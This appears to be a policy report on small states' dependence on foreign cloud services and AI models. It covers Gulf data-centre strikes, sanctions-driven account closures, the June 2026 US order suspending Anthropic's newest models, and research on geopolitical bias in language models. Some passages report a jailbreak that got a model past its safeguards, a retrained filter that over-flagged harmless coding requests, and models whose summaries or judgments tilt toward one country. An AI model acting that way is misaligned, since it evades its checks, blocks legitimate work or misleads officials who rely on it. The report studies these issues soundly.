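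In the UAE the strikes disabled two of the region's three zones at once, which the usual backup arrangements could not handle. Christian lists outages at three large banks (Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank), two payment companies and Careem, an app millions of people use for rides and food. Government bodies also relied on the damaged services, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain disrupting services* (2026).

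On 24 March, after more drone activity, reporters in Bahrain could not open the government's portal or several other services, according to AFP's *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). In April a second zone failed, and the whole AWS region went offline. On 15 April iGA said it was still providing more than 900 online services through the portal and its apps. If all the services were back by then, the portal was down for about three weeks at most. iGA had presumably moved the portal to machines elsewhere, since AWS was helping customers do so.

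The cloud region has not recovered. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). Work continued on the other two UAE zones, and AWS promised a further update on Bahrain in early 2027. AWS has three sites in Bahrain, but the damage was more than that backup design could withstand (Arab News 2026, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers*). AWS told customers that most of them had already restarted in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach (quoted in Haranas 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). An unknown number had not restarted, or had restarted without all their records.

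Laws meant to protect sovereignty made the damage worse. Government agencies, banks and hospitals in the region often have to keep their data inside the country, and Christian points out that these customers could not legally move to a working region abroad and had to wait. Ukraine had removed a similar rule a week before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 to attract foreign data by applying the customer's own law to it, much as a data embassy does, but a foreign government that kept its only copy in the AWS region would still have lost it.

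Iran may also have attacked the buildings partly because they were American-owned. Haranas reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. An Iranian news agency also published a list of possible targets that included Gulf offices of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Siddharth Yadav, writing for the think tank ORF Middle East, concludes that no supplier stays fully outside a conflict once its technology is part of it. An ordinary government data centre might have been a less likely target, but Iran attacked so many Gulf sites that this is far from certain.

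### The International Criminal Court and Microsoft

The clearest example of sanctions affecting an institution's everyday software is the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which used Microsoft for email and documents. In February 2025 the Trump administration imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, over its arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

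Microsoft denied that it had ever stopped or suspended its services to the court, and its president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial in June. The company did acknowledge that it had been in contact with the court during the process that led to the sanctioned prosecutor's disconnection. These statements are compatible, because the court as a whole kept its service while the prosecutor lost his. It is less clear whether Microsoft or the court's own staff disconnected him, but in either case the cause was an American sanctions order.

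In October 2025 the International Criminal Court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package of open-source programs assembled by a company the German state owns. Any organisation can inspect and run these programs itself, so it does not depend on a foreign supplier to keep its accounts open. The change cannot protect officials from the other effects of sanctions. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court whom the United States sanctioned in August 2025, told Le Monde that American companies had closed his accounts and that he had trouble with banking even in Europe.

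A small state is probably more likely to lose individual accounts than its entire service. If Washington sanctioned a finance minister in the middle of a debt crisis, a nervous supplier might close the minister's account while the rest of the ministry kept working. The government could prepare by giving senior officials a second email service in another jurisdiction and requiring them to use it occasionally.

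### Comparing the dangers

Where the records were and who ran the machines mattered more in these cases than whether a government had chosen "the cloud".

| Case | Where the records were | Who ran the machines | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia's data embassy | Luxembourg | Estonia | Hackers, or a quarrel with Luxembourg |
| Ukraine after 2022 | Several European countries | American companies | A change in American policy |
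| Bahrain before the war | Bahrain | AWS | Attack at home, or a change in American policy |

Bahrain kept its records at home with a foreign supplier, so it faced both the physical risks of local storage and the political risks of depending on a foreign company. Governments often choose this arrangement because local storage seems to give them more sovereignty, and it does give them faster service and some local legal control. But for a country that faces invasion or a major hurricane, moving a copy abroad replaces a large, well-documented danger with a smaller one. I know of no case in which the United States has ordered a company to switch off a friendly small state's registers. A government that expects American sanctions still needs a copy abroad, but should not keep it on an American cloud.

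Ordinary outages are more common than either danger. In October 2025 a worldwide cloud fault disrupted some Bahraini government systems, although there was no war and AWS had data centres in the country. iGA acknowledged the disruption and declared the problem solved the same day in *Digital Government Services are now operating normally after resolving the technical issue* (2025).

Price rises are slower but can cost more over time. Suppose a ministry pays US$2 million a year and would have to spend US$4 million once to move to a rival that charges the same. If it plans to use the service for four more years, its provider could raise the price by up to half before moving would save money. If the ministry cut the cost of moving to US$1 million, the provider could raise the price by only an eighth. A small state has little else to bargain with. AWS's revenue is running at US$169 billion a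 year, more than three times Bahrain's GDP.

### Copies, rehearsals and keys

The best-supported remedy is a second copy, as long as no single event can take out both. If each of two sites has a 2 per cent chance of being lost in a given year, and the losses are unrelated, both will be lost in the same year about once in 2,500 years. If there is also a 1 per cent yearly chance of an event that takes out both, such as a war or a suspended account, the yearly risk of losing both rises to about 1 per cent, about 26 times as high. AWS's zones in Bahrain were separate sites but within range of the same drones. Two AWS regions on different continents would solve that problem, but one sanctions order could close both. The copies therefore need to be in different places, run by different companies and subject to different governments' laws.

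This is affordable because the most important records are small. A population register with 10 kilobytes of text for each of 3 million people takes up 30 gigabytes, less than many phones hold. Adding a megabyte of photographs and fingerprints per person brings the total to about 3 terabytes, which fits on one portable disk and takes about seven hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Even a very poor government could send an encrypted disk to an embassy every week. Keeping a whole set of services ready to run abroad costs far more, so a government has to choose a few. Services for finding people, paying them and sending messages are good candidates.

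A backup copy of government records is useful only if someone has practised restoring it. Software written for one provider's tools may not run on another's, and the person who knows the passwords may be on leave. A government could test its backup by rebuilding one register on a different supplier's machines, using only the stored copy, and timing the work. If the rebuild takes nine days and relief payments would be due in three, the government can fix the problem before an emergency.

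Encryption scrambles the copies so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read them. If the government keeps the key, a provider that receives an American court order can hand over only scrambled files. But ordinary cloud software has to unscramble data to search or change it, so encryption protects stored backups best. Encryption doesn't keep a service running, and it creates a new danger, because a missile that destroys the only key in the capital would make the copy in Frankfurt unreadable. The government therefore needs to store a copy of the key elsewhere, such as in an embassy safe.

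### What a "sovereign cloud" changes

American companies now sell clouds that promise governments more control. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a review for Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, concludes that these offers give real control over some things but more often rearrange dependence than remove it. The institute has received money from several of the companies and one author advises Google, which makes the critical conclusion more credible.

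Meinhardt and colleagues describe three types of cloud offer. In the mildest, the American company still owns and runs everything but adds software controls, such as limits on where it processes data. Microsoft, for example, lets customers hold their encryption keys outside its cloud and withdraw them at any time, which makes the data unreadable to Microsoft. The company is still subject to American law. Microsoft and AWS have promised to fight any order to suspend services in Europe, which Meinhardt and colleagues read as an admission that such an order is possible. A Caribbean government would need a similar promise in its own contract.

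The next type puts a local company in charge of a cloud built on American technology. In France, S3NS, which the defence company Thales controls, runs on Google's technology, and Bleu, a venture of the French companies Orange and Capgemini, runs on Microsoft's. An American order for data should have much less force against a French operator, but the operator still needs American software. Few small states have a company that could run such a cloud. AWS's European cloud is physically separate and has EU-resident staff, but AWS owns it, so the legal protection is weaker.

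The strictest type of sovereign cloud is cut off from the supplier's network, and sometimes from the internet, and is run by security-cleared local staff. Malaysia has one that uses Google's technology. Such a system should keep working if its supplier stops cooperating, although it would gradually go out of date without software updates. Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how disconnected some of these systems are. The systems are also usually inside the country, so a government that bought one for secrecy would still need a copy of its data abroad.

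Offers built around AI have similar limits. By June 2026, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had helped set up what it calls AI factories in 25 countries, often with a national telecoms company such as Telconet in Ecuador. These give local engineers computing power they might otherwise wait years for. But moving to another chipmaker would mean rewriting much of the software, and American export controls can delay chip deliveries, as happened with Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. OpenAI's programme for governments offers access to its models, adapted to local languages, but not ownership of them. A government that relied on the models Anthropic switched off in June 2026 would have lost access to them even if it had a local data centre.

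Sovereign versions also cost more and are harder to run than ordinary clouds. For a government with a small budget, I would prioritize an independent copy, a yearly rehearsal and keys in two places, because they guard against more of what has gone wrong so far and existing staff can do most of the work. A cloud run by a local partner makes more sense for records that another government would want to read, such as a debt negotiating position or the identities of refugees.

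## The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's newest models

A government that rents an AI model over the internet has no copy of its own. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the American company Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company switched both off for everyone that evening, and they came back on 1 July. Older Claude models kept working, so the episode probably did most users little lasting harm. But the US government had withdrawn a running AI service from every other country at once, including allies, without notice.

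### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public, and automatic filters stopped it from helping with most hacking-related tasks. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use it to find and fix weaknesses in software. About 200 firms had access to Mythos by early June, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

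The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence for access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Customers who used the models through large cloud platforms also lost access, because the duty to comply fell on Anthropic, not the platforms.

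Anthropic's staff flew to Washington and met officials on Monday 15 June, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #173*. On Friday 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic could also use the model. Lutnick's letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on Tuesday 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

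| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Customers worldwide | Project Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | Customers worldwide | Approved US organisations, with other partners to follow |

The last entry in the table matters to foreign governments because, even after the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over giving Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad.

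### The dispute over the safeguards

Anthropic said the June letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. It later learned that officials had seen a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. The researchers had jailbroken Fable 5, meaning they got past some of its safeguards, and the model had then identified several software weaknesses. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both Sacks's account and Anthropic's.

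Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was narrow and that other models on the market could find the same weaknesses. It argued that recalling every company's products over such findings would halt the release of new models across the industry. After two weeks of tests, it reported that all eight of the other models it had tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the most serious result in the Amazon report. If that is right, the order kept foreigners from something they could easily get elsewhere. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching this conclusion, though the government could run the same tests.

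Officials may also have acted because they feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities, according to single-source reporting described by Tech Policy Press. This would explain some urgency, but not why the order covered a hospital in France or a ministry in Fiji.

The administration was also already feuding with the company. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company tried to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, a former Trump official who now criticises the administration's treatment of Anthropic, said he could not tell whether the later order was aimed at the company or came from extreme caution about security (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Others thought Anthropic had provoked the order by advertising how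 dangerous its technology was.

The officials' motive matters to foreign customers. If officials acted because of what the model could do, a ministry can roughly predict that the products best at hacking are at risk. If they acted because of the feud, any product from a company out of favour in Washington is at risk, and testing the product would not reveal that.

### Why the order was legally new

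American export controls normally apply to things that cross a border, such as chips, machines and technical documents. They also cover showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department usually consults the public before making a new rule, but it can impose a licence requirement on a single company at once by sending it an "is informed" letter. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

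A model is harder to fit into this law than a chip. Its weights are a file, and sending that file abroad looks much like sending a blueprint. But when an official in Kingston asks Fable 5 to summarise a flood report, the file stays on computers that Anthropic controls, and only the question and the answer travel. A rule against exporting the weights would therefore not affect the official. Rozenshtein thinks the government could also argue that certain answers, such as ones that would help a cyberattack, are controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but to justify blocking the flood summary too, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to separate harmful answers from harmless ones.

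The June letter covered all use of the models by foreigners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the Commerce Department had taken the opposite view for years. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that were still on its website, the department had advised that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

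The department relied on a 2018 law that lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation meant to keep goods from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that concern about those services had a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using it to justify a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to cancel the order. Planet's customers had no such option when the company withheld satellite images at Washington's request. But a lawsuit is a poor remedy in a crisis, because few cases of this kind finish within the 18 days that the controls on Fable 5 lasted.

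### The three-tier rule of January 2025

The United States had tried a more systematic approach a year and a half earlier, when the outgoing Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies received preferential treatment. Countries under arms embargoes faced a near-total ban, and all others, including Singapore and Estonia, limits on how much AI computing power they could import.

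The framework also restricted exports of model weights for the first time. It covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with more than 10^26 calculations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing a million billion calculations a second, would take about four months to do that many. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, explains that the rule exempted models whose weights anyone could download, and closed models weaker than the best downloadable ones. The rule did not apply to ordinary customers who used a model over the internet.

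The Trump administration announced in May 2025, before the main obligations took effect, that it would rescind and replace the framework and would not enforce it in the meantime. No replacement followed. This left companies unsure whether the department was still enforcing an older licence requirement for advanced chips, and in May 2026 it had to issue guidance on that requirement, according to Baker McKenzie.

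On paper the framework was harsher on most small states than anything in force today. Allies in the middle tier objected strongly, and with reason, because the limits would have slowed any data centre they tried to build. But the rule was published, so a government could see which tier it was in, plan for the limits, and argue for a better one. Under the June 2026 letter, Britain, Malawi and China had the same status for 18 days, and none of them could look up the criteria.

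### How much foreign users lost

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when it was withdrawn, so few governments can have depended on it. Its customers could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, which already handled requests that Fable's filters blocked. But Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had built the new models into their daily work and had to stop in the middle of tasks. Withdrawing a model that had been in use for a year would have disrupted far more users.

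How much a government loses when a model is withdrawn depends mainly on whether its software can switch to another one. Suppose a disaster office uses an AI model to sort 20,000 written damage reports by urgency after a hurricane. The newest model misclassifies 4 per cent of them and an older one 6 per cent. (These figures are invented.) Switching to the older model would add 400 errors. If the software cannot switch, staff have to read the reports themselves. At three minutes each, that would take a team of ten 1,000 hours in total, or two and a half weeks, about as long as the models were unavailable.

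The newest models seem most valuable in a cyberattack. In 2022 Costa Rica declared a national emergency after criminals attacked its government's computers and demanded a ransom, and Mythos 5 is better than almost any human expert at finding the weaknesses that attackers use. But most small states lost little here. Governments outside Project Glasswing had never had Mythos, and Fable's filters passed requests about cybersecurity to Opus 4.8, so these governments had much the same help with an attack before, during and after the withdrawal. Woodward and Rogoyski also stress that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords, which a ministry can fix without a frontier model.

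On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI announced that, at the US government's request, it would first offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. A foreign ministry that wanted the newest American technology that week would therefore have struggled to get it from either Anthropic or OpenAI. Both companies still sold older models, and Chinese models were also on sale.

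The terms of the withdrawal are more worrying than its effects. The department gave no notice and made no exception for allies or emergencies. It lifted the controls but kept the legal powers it had used, and Bove mentions the risk that the government could switch the models off again. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the objection that June 2026 was an aberration and that commercial pressure on Washington will prevent a repeat. They reply that governments tend to reuse an instrument once they have shown that it works, but admit that they are generalising from one case.

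I think the quick return of Fable 5 is less reassuring than it looks. Foreigners got it back so soon partly because Americans had lost it too. Officials had hundreds of millions of users to think about, and a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American industry. If Anthropic and its rivals learn to verify nationality, a future order could exempt American customers, and far fewer people in Washington would press to lift it. The exemptions of 26 June already went in this direction, since the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American.

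Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a newly trained filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. Customers abroad who used Fable 5 to maintain software got a more restrictive tool because of negotiations they had no part in.

### Reactions in Canada, France and smaller countries

Reporters asked Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, about the order on 14 June during his visit to Ireland. He blamed nobody for it, but said his country would be at fault if it did not "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). Carney, a former central banker, compared the danger to the links between banks that spread the financial crisis of 2008 (Stan, *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*,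 2026). The comparison fits the cloud platforms well, since one letter to one supplier stopped the same models on several of them at once. It fits Anthropic's rivals less well, because they probably gained customers, whereas in 2008 the losses at one bank weakened others.

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the G7 leaders that same week. He welcomed the American recognition that the most advanced models could be dangerous but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to SecurityWeek. He also warned that European governments could not build on models that others might switch off overnight. At the summit on 17 June, he explored whether companies could supply the models through "trusted partners" in other countries. The National (2026) quoted sources who presented this as a way to keep China from catching up with American and European technology.

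The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. Canada supported the proposal, but the meeting produced nothing binding (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). The European Commission accepted that there were serious risks to control but argued that controls should not discriminate against trusted partners, Euronews reported.

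Governments of small states were much less prominent in the argument. The clearest statement from a small country came from Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, who said that Europe could not keep building its technology on access that a foreign government can end overnight. She was not speaking for Finland's government or for the smallest and poorest users. A German colleague, Sergey Lagodinsky, wanted the EU to work with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore, according to Fortune (2026).

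The term "trusted partner" appeals to countries that expect to qualify. No G7 member is a small state in this report's sense, and a list that began with the G7 and a few wealthy allies could put Jamaica or Malawi in the same position as the middle tier of the 2025 framework would have.

### China's power to restrict its own models

A government that distrusts Washington after June 2026 might turn to Chinese suppliers, as the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts some will. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China has its own export controls and could use them on its companies' future models, for example if somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. The US government acted out of roughly the same kind of fear.

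Compliance Week, a trade publication, argues that China has had a system for controlling the release of AI models since 2023 and would need only a few additions to restrict who receives them. China has not added such restrictions. Many of its best models are open-weight, so copies that a government has already downloaded would keep working if China restricted access, though the government might not get later versions. A government that rents a Chinese model from a Chinese company's servers is as exposed to losing access as Anthropic's customers were.

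### Access to the newest models since July

Foreign customers have been able to buy each successor to Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 went on general sale on 1 September, while only vetted partners could use Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1 at a lower price and is available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

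The US government is more involved in these releases than it used to be. An executive order of 2 June, ten days before the letter, asked agencies to design a voluntary arrangement for companies to let them examine a new model for up to 30 days. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic also promised officials early access to its most advanced models and faster warnings about weaknesses in their safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading companies have agreed to let the government approve the customers for their strongest systems. An article in Tech Policy Press argued in July that the United States now has a de facto licensing regime for AI models.

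Review before release could help small states. If officials raise their objections while a model is still in testing, foreign customers get it late but do not lose something they already use. A disaster office can cope with a late upgrade much more easily than with losing a service during a storm. However, a company that must show officials its customer list may find it simplest to leave out countries that bring in little money.

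Several months of normal service can give a customer some comfort, but they do not assure future access. The commitments that Anthropic published in June are to the US government, and they give a foreign government no right to notice, an explanation or continued access.

### Negotiated access guarantees

Woodward and Rogoyski propose that governments without their own frontier models should negotiate such rights, alone or in groups. They take as their pattern the agreements by which countries secure supplies of energy and weapons. A guarantee would have four main parts:

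- published criteria for when the supplier state may restrict a model
- consultation with the other government beforehand
- exemptions for allies
- a remedy if the supplier state breaks the agreement

They would add these terms, along with a right to buy a fallback, to the packages of chips, cloud services and models that the United States already promotes abroad. For companies, they suggest contracts that provide notice and time to move to another system. They also want AI developers to set up schemes that, when general access stops, keep certain users connected, such as national cybersecurity agencies and the operators of power grids and hospitals in allied countries.

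A guarantee would place little burden on a supplier state most of the time, because it would matter only in an emergency. For the same reason, it is hard to know beforehand whether the supplier would keep it.

### What would make a promise credible

Anthropic could not have guaranteed continued access by itself. It publicly disagreed with the order but complied within hours, as any American company would have to. The most such a company can offer a foreign ministry in a contract is help switching to another system, so a promise of continued access has to come from the US government.

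The government's promise would last longer as a law. A department that makes a promise by letter can withdraw it the same way, and a new administration dropped the 2025 framework after about four months. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set standards and a defined process if Washington is going to treat these models as assets it can switch on and off, and the Council on Foreign Relations points out that the United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI. If a statute required, say, 14 days' notice before an allied government was cut off, that government could enforce it in court. But Congress would almost certainly leave an exception for urgent threats, and officials would probably have invoked it on 12 June.

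An exemption for 200 named officials in a disaster office, a finance ministry and a cybersecurity team is easier to grant and to keep than one for a whole country. Attackers could open accounts in an exempt country, but that objection hardly applies to officials whose identities the government has already checked. In its letter of 26 June, the Commerce Department exempted listed organisations, including their foreign employees, but this took two weeks and the organisations were American. A small state would need to be on the list before a crisis, and to test the arrangement occasionally with a model it actually uses.

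A promise is also more believable if whoever makes it has a lot to lose by breaking it. Woodward and Rogoyski think assurances about AI are even harder to believe than those about GPS, since private companies own the models and owe duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government. Europe could respond to its doubts about GPS by building a rival system, but Malawi cannot make a comparable threat. A group of states that bought together, and could move together to another supplier, would have a little more bargaining power.

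A small state may have to give up leverage of this kind. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 offers American technology to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", as the law firm Miller & Chevalier reports. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on cooperation with China in exchange for American chips. A small state that signed on similar terms might lose its best substitute in return for a promise it could not enforce. It would do better to offer something else, such as strict controls on who uses its accounts, and stay free to use suppliers from other countries. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 similarly tells the country's national security agencies to use AI models from diverse suppliers and to keep control of the systems they run.

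Advance notice is probably the most valuable term a small state could realistically get. If a ministry needs 15 days to move its work to another model and check the results, it goes without a model for 15 days if it gets no notice and for five if it gets ten days' notice. With 15 days' notice or more, it loses only quality. The ministry can also shorten the interruption by practising the move, which needs no one's permission. If it can cut the time to two days, an order like the one of 12 June would interrupt its work for a weekend.

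## How language models judge countries and crises

When Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 in June 2026, they knew within hours. But a ministry may never notice if a working AI model plays down a neighbour's aggression or describes every clash in the country's north as the start of a war. Researchers have begun to look for such errors by having models vote on United Nations resolutions, advise imaginary leaders and forecast real conflicts. They have found that models differ widely, and that the developer's nationality does not explain these differences well. They have also found that models give weaker answers about poorer and less reported countries. Few of these tests involve the decisions that a small state faces.

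### Where a model's picture of a country comes from

Developers train a language model to predict the next word of its training text, so what it can produce about a country depends on how much people have written about that country, and in which languages. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) compares the number of English-language news articles about conflict with the number of recorded conflict events in 22 countries between January 2020 and February 2026. Israel had about 64 articles per event, Ukraine had four, South Sudan one and Myanmar 0.3. News coverage is only a stand-in for training text, which most developers keep private, but these figures suggest that a model may have little training text about a war that few foreign reporters visit.

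Tuning a language model after its initial training can change which countries it favours. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared the untuned and tuned versions of seven small models, three from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. Bladon and Bent wrote 79 incidents between two countries, filled in different country names, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. In one, a military aircraft strays into a neighbour's airspace and the neighbour shoots it down. The untuned version of Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had almost no preference between China and other countries. The tuned version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. A plain instruction to answer neutrally removed only between a third and just over half of this preference.

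Tuning moved six of the seven models towards their developer's side, with three Chinese models shifting towards China and all three Western ones shifting away from it. The exception was Yi, a Chinese model that moved away from China. With so few models, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. Bladon and Bent could not tell whether developers intended any of this, since tuning for helpfulness or caution might change how a model treats countries as a side effect.

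Some models' answers also depend on the language of the question. Mistral, a French company's model, sided with France only when Bladon and Bent asked in French. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three models' answers were more pro-Russian in the languages of countries where people view Russia more favourably and whose governments have given Ukraine less aid. An official in Cameroon, which uses both English and French, could therefore get different briefings on the same dispute by asking one model in each language.

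### How a tilt could enter a cabinet paper

A ministry is more likely to ask a model for a summary, a list of options or a threat assessment than to ask which of two countries it prefers. Suppose an official has 60 field reports on a border clash, half blaming the neighbour's soldiers and half blaming smugglers, and asks a model to summarise the 12 most useful. A fair selection would include about six of each. If the model is half as likely to pick a report that blames soldiers as one that blames smugglers, it will pick about four that blame soldiers and eight that blame smugglers. Every sentence in the summary could be true, but the minister would see twice as many reports blaming smugglers as soldiers, when the full set was evenly split.

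A model's bias could change the order of a list of options or leave one out. A tired official given three options that don't include mediation by a regional body may not think to add it. A threat assessment reduces a lot of evidence to one word, such as "escalating", and a minister can't tell from that word what the model left out. Large foreign ministries have desk officers who would notice a strange assessment of the country they cover. In a small ministry, the person who asked the model may be the only specialist.

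### Four models vote at the United Nations

Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, tested models on UN General Assembly resolutions that governments had voted on. The test covered the 5,555 resolutions adopted in regular sessions between 1946 and 2025 for which members' recorded votes differed. Chupilkin gave the full text of each one to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek's chat model. Each model was told to judge only the content, not to assume that it represented any country, and to answer with a single word for support, abstention or opposition.

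GPT-5 supported 97.3 per cent of the resolutions and DeepSeek supported 37.8 per cent. DeepSeek's most common answer was to oppose them.

| Model | Resolutions supported | Nearest permanent Security Council member, 2001–2025 (distance) | Distance from the United States | Support where the US voted no and China and Russia voted yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | Russia (0.25) | 2.41 | 96.1% |
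| Gemini | 88.5% | Russia (0.14) | 2.27 | 83.4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 77.8% | Russia (0.18) | 2.01 | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek | 37.8% | France (0.41) | 1.46 | 36.1% |

The distances come from a method that political scientists developed to compare governments. It places every government and every model on a line, at the positions that best account for how they all voted. Resolutions that split governments along consistent lines count for more than ones that nearly everyone supports, and resolutions that return year after year make positions from different periods comparable. One unit is the standard deviation of the positions, a measure of how spread out they are. All four models, including the three built by American companies, were farther from the United States than from any other permanent member of the UN Security Council. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, was nearest to France.

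Individual resolutions suggest that the apparent sympathy with Moscow in the table arises because American AI models, which represent no country, tend to endorse the principle in a resolution's opening lines, while governments vote on the whole text with their own interests in mind. In December 2020 the Assembly adopted a resolution on the right to food by 187 votes to 2. The United States voted no, and all four models supported it. The text declares hunger an outrage, but it also has contested provisions on trade, finance and technology transfer. On texts like this, most countries vote differently from the United States.

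All the selected resolutions had passed, so a high rate of support is normal. Mexico supported 92.6 per cent and Indonesia 91.4 per cent. Chupilkin also points out that a single scale cannot capture everything, so a model could be near Russia overall and still disagree with it sharply about Ukraine.

### Why GPT-5 agrees with Timor-Leste

Chupilkin also used a simpler measure of agreement. It codes opposition as −1, abstention as 0 and support as 1, and compares a model with a country on the N resolutions on which both voted:

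S = 1 − Σ(difference²) / (4N)

The score is 1 if the two always agree and 0 if one always supports what the other opposes. Here is the calculation for four invented votes.

| Resolution | Model | Country | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to clean water | Support (1) | Support (1) | 0 |
| Arms embargo | Support (1) | Abstain (0) | 1 |
| Seabed commission | Abstain (0) | Abstain (0) | 0 |
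| Trade sanctions | Support (1) | Oppose (−1) | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 5, and 4N is 16, so S = 1 − 5/16, or about 0.69. The one direct clash lowers S four times as much as the disagreement over the embargo.

On this measure, GPT-5's closest match was Timor-Leste, a state of under 1.5 million people, with a score of 0.982 over 1,749 votes. Seychelles and Cabo Verde came next. Such a high score does not by itself show that GPT-5 would give officials in Dili unusually suitable advice, because a model and a country that support most resolutions can score this high while disagreeing on every resolution that either of them doubts. If each abstains on 4 resolutions in every 100 and supports the rest, and they never abstain on the same ones, they differ by one point on eight votes, so S = 1 − 8/400 = 0.98, almost exactly GPT-5's score with Timor-Leste.

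A high score can therefore come from a shared habit of voting yes. A government's own judgement shows mostly when it breaks with the majority, so Timor-Leste's diplomats would learn more by checking how the model voted on the few dozen votes where they did. The two measures can also rank the same countries differently. The agreement score puts GPT-5, Gemini and Claude Sonnet closest to China in this century, and DeepSeek farthest from it.

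### Judging the Security Council's members

Results differ when researchers ask models about countries instead of policies. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3, a small Mistral model and Qwen3 on five tasks based on 722 records from the UN Security Council. The models had to choose the less cooperative of two permanent members, rank all five on various topics, vote as a named country, guess who had blocked a resolution, and write headlines. Overall, their answers tended to favour Britain, France and the United States over China and Russia.

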